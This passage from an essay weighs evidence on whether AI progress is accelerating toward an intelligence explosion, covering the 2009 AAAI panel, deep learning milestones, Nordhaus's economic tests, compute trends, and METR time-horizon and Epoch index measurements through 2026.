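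Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to describe different classes of accelerating intelligence, so that technical work could show how likely each was. Ord's growth equation is the sort of tool they wanted. Their request fits poorly with the advice to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, because an event without a clear definition has no clear probability.

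Critics soon objected that the panel had published no argument for its scepticism. The interim report is a few pages long, gives no vote count, and does not identify which premise of Good's or Kurzweil's reasoning the members rejected. The promised final report did not resolve this, and AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and slides from a July 2009 conference briefing. The objection is serious, because outsiders cannot check a conclusion published without its argument. The members may still have had good reasons, most likely the familiar ones that self-improving programs had failed and that narrow abilities did not carry over to other tasks.

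Such a verdict has some value even without an argument, because specialists know things that the public record leaves out, especially the failures that Minsky complained nobody published. Their view that research was moving slowly is informed evidence about the rate of progress. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, since a field heading for one may look much like any other until machines can design better machines.

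Suppose, again with invented figures, that a panel of leading researchers would be sceptical with a probability of 0.9 if progress were steady and 0.6 if it were accelerating, since experts are slow to notice a change. The observer who gave acceleration a 20 per cent chance in 2006 would then lower that estimate to 14 per cent after hearing the panel's scepticism. If the panel had instead announced that progress was speeding up, the observer would have raised the estimate to 50 per cent. Most people expected the panel to be sceptical, so they learned little when it was.

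The panel's view is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its twenty-five members talked for months and then reported one overall view, which is closer to one independent opinion than to twenty-five. They had read the same papers and knew how badly the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s had damaged the field's reputation, which gave them a motive for caution, just as Kurzweil's critics found a motive for his hopes. Skill at AI research also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it, since Simon, Newell and Minsky were leading experts when they made the early predictions that failed. The panel's opinion could also change, and Selman himself later described how far views in the field had shifted.

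## 2010–2022: deep learning and the first statistical tests of acceleration

Selman, one of the AAAI panel's two chairs, looked back on it about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a talk. He recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but felt no great urgency, and that its members had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, because progress "appears to be accelerating dramatically".

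Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Programs for planning, search and reasoning had always relied on people to supply a description of the world, because robots could not see or hear well enough to produce one. In his view, even the desert car Stanley had driven "blind", despite its camera. Once perception worked, engineers could use methods developed over decades. Selman also cited computing power, data that large numbers of people had supplied online, and investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale the field had never seen.

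If perception had been the bottleneck, the speed-up could have been a one-time gain from removing it, fast at first and slower once the older methods had been put to use. Selman also admitted that the field had not seen the advance coming and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. That is a reason to discount expert forecasts in either direction, including his own next one. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) includes a project summary that describes a general consensus that progress was accelerating and that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. There was no such consensus on the date, as the highly cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a median of 2050.

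The economist Robin Hanson had been asking AI researchers a stricter question. In *AI Progress Estimate* he asked how far each field, as people had understood it at the start, had progressed over twenty years, so that nobody could pick out afterwards the parts that had gone well. Peter Norvig told him in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable. Aaron Dollar, a roboticist, said that his subfield, robotic grasping, had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to human ability, but that he had seen noticeable acceleration. At a constant pace, 1 per cent in twenty years leaves almost 2,000 years to go, but if the pace doubled every five years (an invented figure), the rest would take about 33. The forecast depends on the doubling time, which can't be worked out from an impression of acceleration alone.

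### One learning method for sight, speech and games

The method behind the change was deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. A perceptron cannot pick out the case where exactly one of two inputs is on, but one intermediate unit solves the problem. It switches on when both inputs are on, and the final unit adds the inputs and subtracts twice the intermediate signal. The hard part was getting a machine to find such weights for itself. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, does this. The network gives an answer and the program measures the error E. It then works backwards through the layers, calculates how much E would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

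w → w − η·∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The rule is the same for pictures, sounds and games, so engineers can use it wherever they have examples and a measure of error. Selman dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s and thought they had needed only several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. He took their success as support for Hans Moravec's view that ability follows hardware.

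The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a new photograph belonged to. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million weights, which they trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its five guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival. The table gives the winners' error rates when trained only on the contest's images.

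| Year | Winner's error | Reduction on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 23% |

Progress, measured by the proportional cut in errors, sped up sharply in 2012 and stayed fast for four years. This acceleration was clearer than any in the chess record, and it broke the pattern Grace had found in six other fields, where better algorithms brought small gains along fairly smooth curves. But the slower rate before 2012 was measured over a single interval. The later slowdown is weak evidence about the method, because a person who practised the task made errors about 5 per cent of the time and some of the photographs had doubtful labels.

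In speech recognition, the new networks replaced the earlier method of estimating P(A | W), one half of Jelinek's formula. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used them to cut the share of words their system got wrong in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. A few years later, networks also replaced phrase counts in machine translation.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. One of its networks proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could skip nearly all of the 130,000 possible pairs of moves. It learned first from 30 million positions in human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo still searched ahead as chess programs do, which fitted Selman's expectation that researchers would combine learned perception with older techniques.

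Its successor AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules and no human games. In each position it looked ahead along a few hundred lines of play that its network suggested. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so the program trained the network to choose the search's move and to predict the result of the game. The better network then guided a better search. After nine hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6, although it examined only 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. The same algorithm took twelve hours to learn shogi and thirteen days to learn Go.

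AlphaZero's method could learn shogi from the rules alone, a kind of transfer that chess programs had never managed. DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network was no use at shogi. People also had to write down the rules and decide how to represent the board, but that is far less work than the decades of tuning that had gone into chess programs. The method's limits reduce its significance for a singularity. It needs a perfect simulator in which practice uses only computing time, and few tasks outside games offer one. AlphaZero improved its own weights very quickly, but its playing strength levelled off in each game, and, like Samuel's checkers program, it could not change its own learning algorithm.

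### A single trained system for many tasks

In 2020 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next fragment of text, using hundreds of billions of fragments from web pages and books. Users could give it a new task by writing a few solved examples before the question, without changing its weights. It could translate, answer quiz questions, correct grammar and do arithmetic. In OpenAI's test it got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and 9 per cent of the five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so memory cannot account for the three-digit score.

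GPT-3 therefore showed far more transfer within one system than any earlier program in the record. The transfer was uneven, and on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 did little better than guessing. Its training text also contained examples of most things that people do in writing, so the phrase "a task its makers did not prepare it for" fits quiz questions less closely than it fits shogi.

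Selman had named one such goal in advance, listing common-sense reasoning among the important unknowns. In his example, from the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, and the reader has to work out whether "it" is the ball or the table. Bar-Hillel's toy box in the pen poses the same kind of problem. GPT-3 answered nearly 90% of 273 such puzzles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, though almost half of the puzzles had also appeared in its training text.

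Deep learning had by then changed the answer on transfer. Selman's *The State of AI* (2024) listed vision, translation, decision-making and language as the areas it had transformed since about 2012. He wrote of an "incredible acceleration of progress", but the figure he gave with it measures research effort. Submissions to the major conferences had risen from about 1,000 papers to more than 10,000 in a decade.

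### Did computers improve faster than exponentially?

Several groups had meanwhile begun to test for acceleration statistically, starting with the machines themselves. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took six series of measurements that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected: how much data a device stores, how much a cable carries and how fast a machine calculates, with a version of each that took cost into account. Five of the six reach back into the nineteenth century, to punch cards and mechanical calculators. The researchers kept only the record-breaking values and fitted this curve:

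y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers to estimate from the data. As λ approaches 0, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. The curve also solves the growth equation dx/dt = kx^p with p = 1 − λ, so a negative λ means hyperbolic growth and a singularity at a finite date. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would shrink by 25 days every year, and a quantity that now doubles in eighteen months would become infinite in about 22 years. The fit also allowed for the tendency of neighbouring records to have errors in the same direction, because treating the records as independent would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

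λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series. Kurzweil was right that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, at least over a century or more.

The data did not settle whether growth was still speeding up. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two plain exponentials joined at a break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken curve beat the hyperbola in five series out of six, and the double exponential came behind the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal because two joined exponentials describe a growth rate that rose once and has been constant since, whereas the hyperbola's doubling times keep shrinking to zero. The economist William Nordhaus had read the history of computing in the first way, with one major break around the Second World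 War. All these curves run close together through the past and, as Nagy and colleagues put it, "diverge wildly" afterwards.

Nagy and colleagues distinguished the mathematical singularity in their curve from the technological one in Kurzweil's book. Their estimates of when the curve would reach its singularity were too uncertain to be useful, and since no machine can perform infinitely well, they took the hyperbola as a warning that the trend would have to break. One possible cause was the cost of a chip factory, which was doubling every three years.

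### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If machine intelligence were transforming the world, the economy should eventually grow faster. Norvig made that point in 2007 with a single data series. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out which economic statistics should change and in which direction, and dated the arrival of a singularity to when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

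Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily buyers can substitute information for other goods, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to other goods every year and the elasticity is 1.25, buyers shift towards computing by more than its price falls, and its share of their spending grows by 10 × (1.25 − 1) = 2.5 per cent a year. A 2 per cent share becomes 2.6 per cent in a decade, which is close to what happened to computers after 2000. If this continues for long enough, computing comes to dominate the economy, which then grows at computing's pace. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks, and however fast computers improve, the economy's growth settles at the pace of whatever they cannot replace, such as food.

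The effect is stronger on the production side, because machines also help to produce more machines. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth went "off the charts" after about seventy years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero. He then checked the American data for seven signs of such acceleration.

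| Symptom of an approaching singularity | Found? | Time to 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with the fastest-growing productivity | no | |
| Productivity growth accelerates | no | |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | yes | about 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | no | |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | no | |
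| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes | over 100 years |
| Wage growth accelerates | no | |

The two positive results were weak. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. Growth in the simulation passes 20 per cent when that share reaches 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 at the observed pace. Nordhaus did not know why the share was rising. Other analysts suspected that much of the increase came from housing or measurement errors, so he thought his estimates were probably an upper limit. Information capital grew mainly through software and research, while computers and related equipment fell from 4.5 per cent of private capital in 1990 to 3.7 per cent in 2012.

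The published version, Nordhaus (2021), replaced the tests on capital prices and wages with two others. The first was whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and the estimates could not be distinguished from 1. The second was whether faulty statistics conceal rapid growth, as Kurzweil had argued in reply to Norvig. The working paper had already considered this argument. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of the economy. If the statistics missed ten percentage points a year of productivity growth in those products, which Nordhaus thought was surely the upper limit, they would understate overall productivity growth by a quarter of a point a year. (The paper prints a tenth of this, apparently by a slip.) Adding a quarter of a point to the 1.0 per cent a year of 2000–2014 gives about the average since 1949, so even the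 corrected figure shows no acceleration.

These tests are good evidence that the economy was not accelerating by 2014, but poor evidence about what would follow human-level AI. An intelligence explosion would begin in research laboratories and show up late in national statistics, so the 2014 figures would probably have looked the same whether or not one was a few decades away. Nordhaus also assumed that capital improves at a fixed rate set outside his model, so the model contains no loop in which AI improves AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) dropped that assumption, let the economy accumulate the data that improves its machines, and still derived output that becomes infinite in finite time.

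One of the negative results, for the ratio of capital to output, may not count against a singularity. Capital may accumulate before automation raises output, but eventually each unit of capital should produce more, so the ratio should fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which continues the exercise and still reported no decisive evidence in July 2026, left out this ratio.

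### What it costs to keep Moore's law going

Economists had long assumed that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant rate of growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, a ratio they called research productivity.

Moore's law was the clearest case of falling research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, which is 35 per cent a year. The 2017 working-paper version added up the research spending of thirty chip makers and eleven equipment manufacturers and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold by 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth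 of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years. A research force of the 1971 size, facing the problems of 2014, would have raised chip density by 2 per cent a year. The decline was large however research spending was defined, but its size varied. It was 8-fold under the narrowest definition for the whole industry and 347-fold for Intel alone. Research productivity also fell sharply for crop yields and new drugs, and for the American economy as a whole it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

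*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses these findings against people who expect AI to transform the economy. They would expect research productivity to double, but it has been halving about every 13 years. The objection works against Kurzweil's idea of a law that runs by itself, because a fast-growing number of people produced the steady exponential he plotted, and that number cannot grow so fast forever.

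Bloom and colleagues' finding is less damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion, as their own numbers show. In Ord's terms, extra researchers raise the growth rate through the exponent λ, and the growing difficulty of new ideas lowers it through β. Chip density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent, so the two effects cancelled out. This means 35β = 6.8λ, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If chips could do the research, so that research effort rose as fast as chip density, growth would keep accelerating whenever λ was larger than β, and Moore's law would therefore have accelerated. Even the Intel figures put β at only about two-fifths of λ. The weak point is the assumption that chips could do the research. Between 1971 and 2014 people did it, new chips had to wait for new factories, and the data don't show how much of the research or the factory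 building machines could take over.

### Faster inputs and faster progress

Growth in AI's own inputs did speed up. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many calculations it took to train 123 notable systems since 1952.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 |
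| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 |
| 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 |

The computation used to train AI systems grew in line with Moore's law until 2010, and more than fourfold a year after that. From late 2015 a few companies trained systems a hundred times larger than the rest, starting with AlphaGo. The break around 2010 is robust, since starting the new era in 2012 hardly changes the result. The separate trend for the largest systems is less robust, because Sevilla and colleagues chose which systems to include by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. Earlier studies had found doubling times of 3.4 months for 2012–2018 and more than two years for 2018–2020, but they used fewer systems and did not separate the largest from the others.

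Most of the extra growth had to come from bigger budgets. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and the computing power used for training grows 4.3-fold a year, spending on each system has to triple annually. At that rate, spending of $1,000 per system would reach $59 million after ten years and $3.5 trillion after twenty.

Faster growth in computing need not produce continuing acceleration in ability. Chess programs gained 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Where ability rises by a fixed amount in this way, a move from doubling computing every 21 months to doubling it every 6 makes yearly gains almost four times as large, after which they stay constant. Progress speeds up once, when computing budgets start growing faster, and slows again when they stop growing. The ImageNet error rate fell by 9 per cent in one year and by roughly 30 to 45 per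 cent in each of the next four, which fits a single speed-up about as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the measure, because the same increase in inputs can produce a small gain on one measure and a large gain on another. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in training computation, which looks like slowly diminishing returns. Yet on two-digit sums, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights was right only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion was right every time. The 2010 break identified by Sevilla and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that people started putting more into AI, but it leaves open whether each unit of ability was taking more or less input to obtain.

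### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil could also point to his own record of predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements, in a random order, and counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged all 172.

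| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

Kurzweil's hit rate was thus a little over two in five. Volunteers on a website rated him worse, judging 57 per cent of his predictions false or weakly false, but they worked without randomisation or blinding. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another.

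Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive, since many of the predictions were specific and some failed for that reason. One was that people would harvest idle computers across the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They were less impressed by the gap between the volunteers' marks and Kurzweil's own, which suggested that he did not learn much from feedback. They advised trusting his model, the continuing exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement.

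They did not place the same trust in the law of accelerating returns. They asked whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently, with a larger meteor strike, say, or a second and more virulent Black Death in Europe. Moore's law probably would have, because it is hard to think of a plausible event that would have stopped it while industrial civilisation carried on. The law of accelerating returns would not, because it fixes the pace of all evolution and technology, and either disaster could have shifted the dates by centuries or millions of years. They concluded that it was best read as "a literary device".

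Kurzweil's correct predictions for 2009 carry little weight as evidence for a singularity because most of them follow from the falling price of computing. Someone who expected computers to keep getting cheaper at the same rate, but expected no progress in AI, would also have predicted that people in 2009 would mostly use portable computers with wireless connections. The predictions that required new machine abilities were more informative. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictating to speech recognisers and would use telephones that translated as they spoke. Neither was common by then, although hardware had improved as fast as expected.

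## 2023–2026: whether measured abilities are accelerating

In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of tasks but did most of them badly. Its successors improved so quickly that existing tests soon became too easy to measure their progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models learn to ace each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) soon after it appears, and that their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it. This produced many short curves, each levelling off near its benchmark's maximum score. To tell whether progress was speeding up, observers needed a single scale for both the models of 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and those of 2025, which could write complex programs. METR proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a person.

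### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in programming and machine-learning research. The easiest set had 66 single steps from software work that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Experts had eight hours for each task in the hardest set. The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempted the same tasks, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

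Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, which is why METR calls h the 50 per cent horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is an hour and β is 0.9. The model then succeeds on 78 per cent of fifteen-minute tasks and 22 per cent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can dependably do an hour of work.

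The horizon also does not measure how long the model works, since it may finish a task that takes a person an hour in a few minutes. METR once estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the METR researcher David Rein spent much of an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), discussing what such a figure means.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin also thinks that METR's timings of people come from a sample that is too small and biased. If the timings were all wrong by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks.

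*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. It included people's failed attempts and allowed for the uncertainty of averages based on only a few attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. There was no data to test for one other possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its times for those tasks are too short, so recent models look weaker than they are and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

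### Whether the doubling time has shortened

When METR reported its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Starting from one hour, twenty months of growth give these horizons:

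| Doubling time | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the old rate) | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months (the new rate) | 47 hours |

The measured 27 hours is well below 47 hours but nearly four times what the old rate predicts, so growth has been faster than the 2025 trend. METR's 3.6-month doubling time describes the trend across many models, while the table's 4.2 months comes from only two endpoints, which METR measured on different tasks.

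A model's measured time horizon can change when the test tasks change, even if the model stays the same. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. According to METR (2026), the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured on people, and the rest had estimated times.

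The effect on the rate of progress is limited, though. If the new long tasks of November 2026 are harder than the old ones by a factor of 2.3, about as much as the measured horizon of the GPT-4 version moved, then 27 hours would be 62 hours on the old scale and the doubling time would be 3.4 months. If they are easier by the same factor, 27 hours would be 12 hours and the doubling time would be 5.6 months. For the doubling time to return to seven months, METR would have to have overstated the horizon by a factor of 3.7.

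The January figures also allow a test of whether the doubling time kept shrinking. The second column of results uses figures from the original set for the oldest models, because METR did not retest them.

| Period starting in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

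On both sets, the later the period starts, the shorter the doubling time, as expected under superexponential growth. But November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in the last row. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, also a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The pace therefore seems to have roughly doubled around 2024 and then held steady. If it had kept accelerating, November's doubling time would have been shorter than 3.6 months, unless the harder tasks hid the acceleration.

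Measurement also became less certain as the horizons grew. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged task set as already nearly saturated. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond them, and a few successes can change the estimate greatly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and warns that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. About a month later, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, a level at which METR called its measurements noisy.

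A second artefact may have inflated growth at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. On 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Part of the fast growth of 2023 and 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch. However, models had passed the thirty-minute mark by early 2025, and growth did not slow afterwards, as it should have if the stretch explained the whole speed-up.

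### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, measures ability in another way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale with a method from educational testing:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 scores 27 per cent, one at 150 scores 73 per cent, and one at 170 scores 95 per cent. Above that level the benchmark can hardly separate two models, but harder benchmarks still can, so the index has no ceiling as long as people keep writing harder tests.

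In December 2025 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Comparing this with METR's figures requires a conversion rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rate of about five points for each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, a relationship other analysts had already noticed.

| Index growth | Points a year | Equivalent doubling time |
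|---|---|---|
| Epoch, before April 2024 | 8 | 7.5 months |
| Epoch, since late 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| OpenAI's internal version, since August 2025 | 16.4 | 3.7 months |

The last two growth figures come from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agreement with METR is close, partly because the exchange rate came from models that both groups had tested. Both sets of numbers show one clear change of pace, in 2024. The later rise from 14 to 16.4 comes from comparing two versions of the index and is too small to mean much.

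Anthropic's own version of the index is the main evidence for a further acceleration. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If progress sped up across the frontier in 2024 and then again at Anthropic, the growth rate has risen twice in four years, which did not happen in any series from the earlier decades of AI.

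There are good reasons to be cautious. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

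The cause is also disputed. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, while METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain it and mostly credits AI's help with research. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that benchmark curves can't settle whether the recent acceleration reflects a new kind of progress or a bigger budget. They are right that the curves alone can't settle this, since a speed-up caused by more spending would look the same on either scale as one caused by AI.

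Progress looks different again on a third measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI published its models' perplexity in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply by GPT-6.2. Over roughly the same three years, METR's horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because developers had found gains in the later stages of training, above all by teaching models to reason before they answer. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the perplexity graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text. Still, the two records together look much like the chain of separate S-curves that Ge, Bastani and Bastani had described, with one technique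 taking over as another slowed.

*METR Time Horizons* used this to forecast that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had started from a tiny share of the computing budget, so it could grow very fast until it took up a sizeable share. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027.

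Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*. He argues that calling progress faster requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that AI has no such scale. Under Epoch's formula, each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, but treating equal factors as equal gains in ability is a convention. Grace had run into the same problem with chess ratings. The objection is strongest against small differences and curves extrapolated years ahead. It is weaker against a change that appears at about the same time in human hours and benchmark odds, though a third scale might not show it.

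### One system, many tasks

The change since the 2000s is much easier to see in transfer. Kurzweil's 2006 list of successes named a different program for each item. In November 2026 the same general model could draft legal work, answer questions from spreadsheets, write software and plan a household task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for one such model. It answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, and passed assignments in a legal benchmark at more than twice the rate of its main rival. These results reflect preparation as well as transfer, because OpenAI also trained the model to follow the templates professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents.

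In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling physical robots, including on tasks for which Anthropic had never explicitly trained it. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. A general model outperforming specialized systems goes beyond anything in the record up to 2022. However, the evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training data to see how closely it resembles those tasks.

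The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and implies that the number of primes below x differs from a smooth formula by at most roughly the square root of x. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

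Unlike the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems that were already known, Claude settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years. Models in the same family also write programs and move robot arms. Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem has come true on any reading, about 58 years late.

The proof is less decisive as evidence about a singularity than as mathematics. A single success cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Alpöge also guided the approach, although he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. And mathematics is one of the fields where a model can practise against an automatic checker that makes no errors, as AlphaZero could in chess. A person could reasonably expect machines to master every subject of that sort, however hard, and remain unsure about the others.

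### Work that no program can mark

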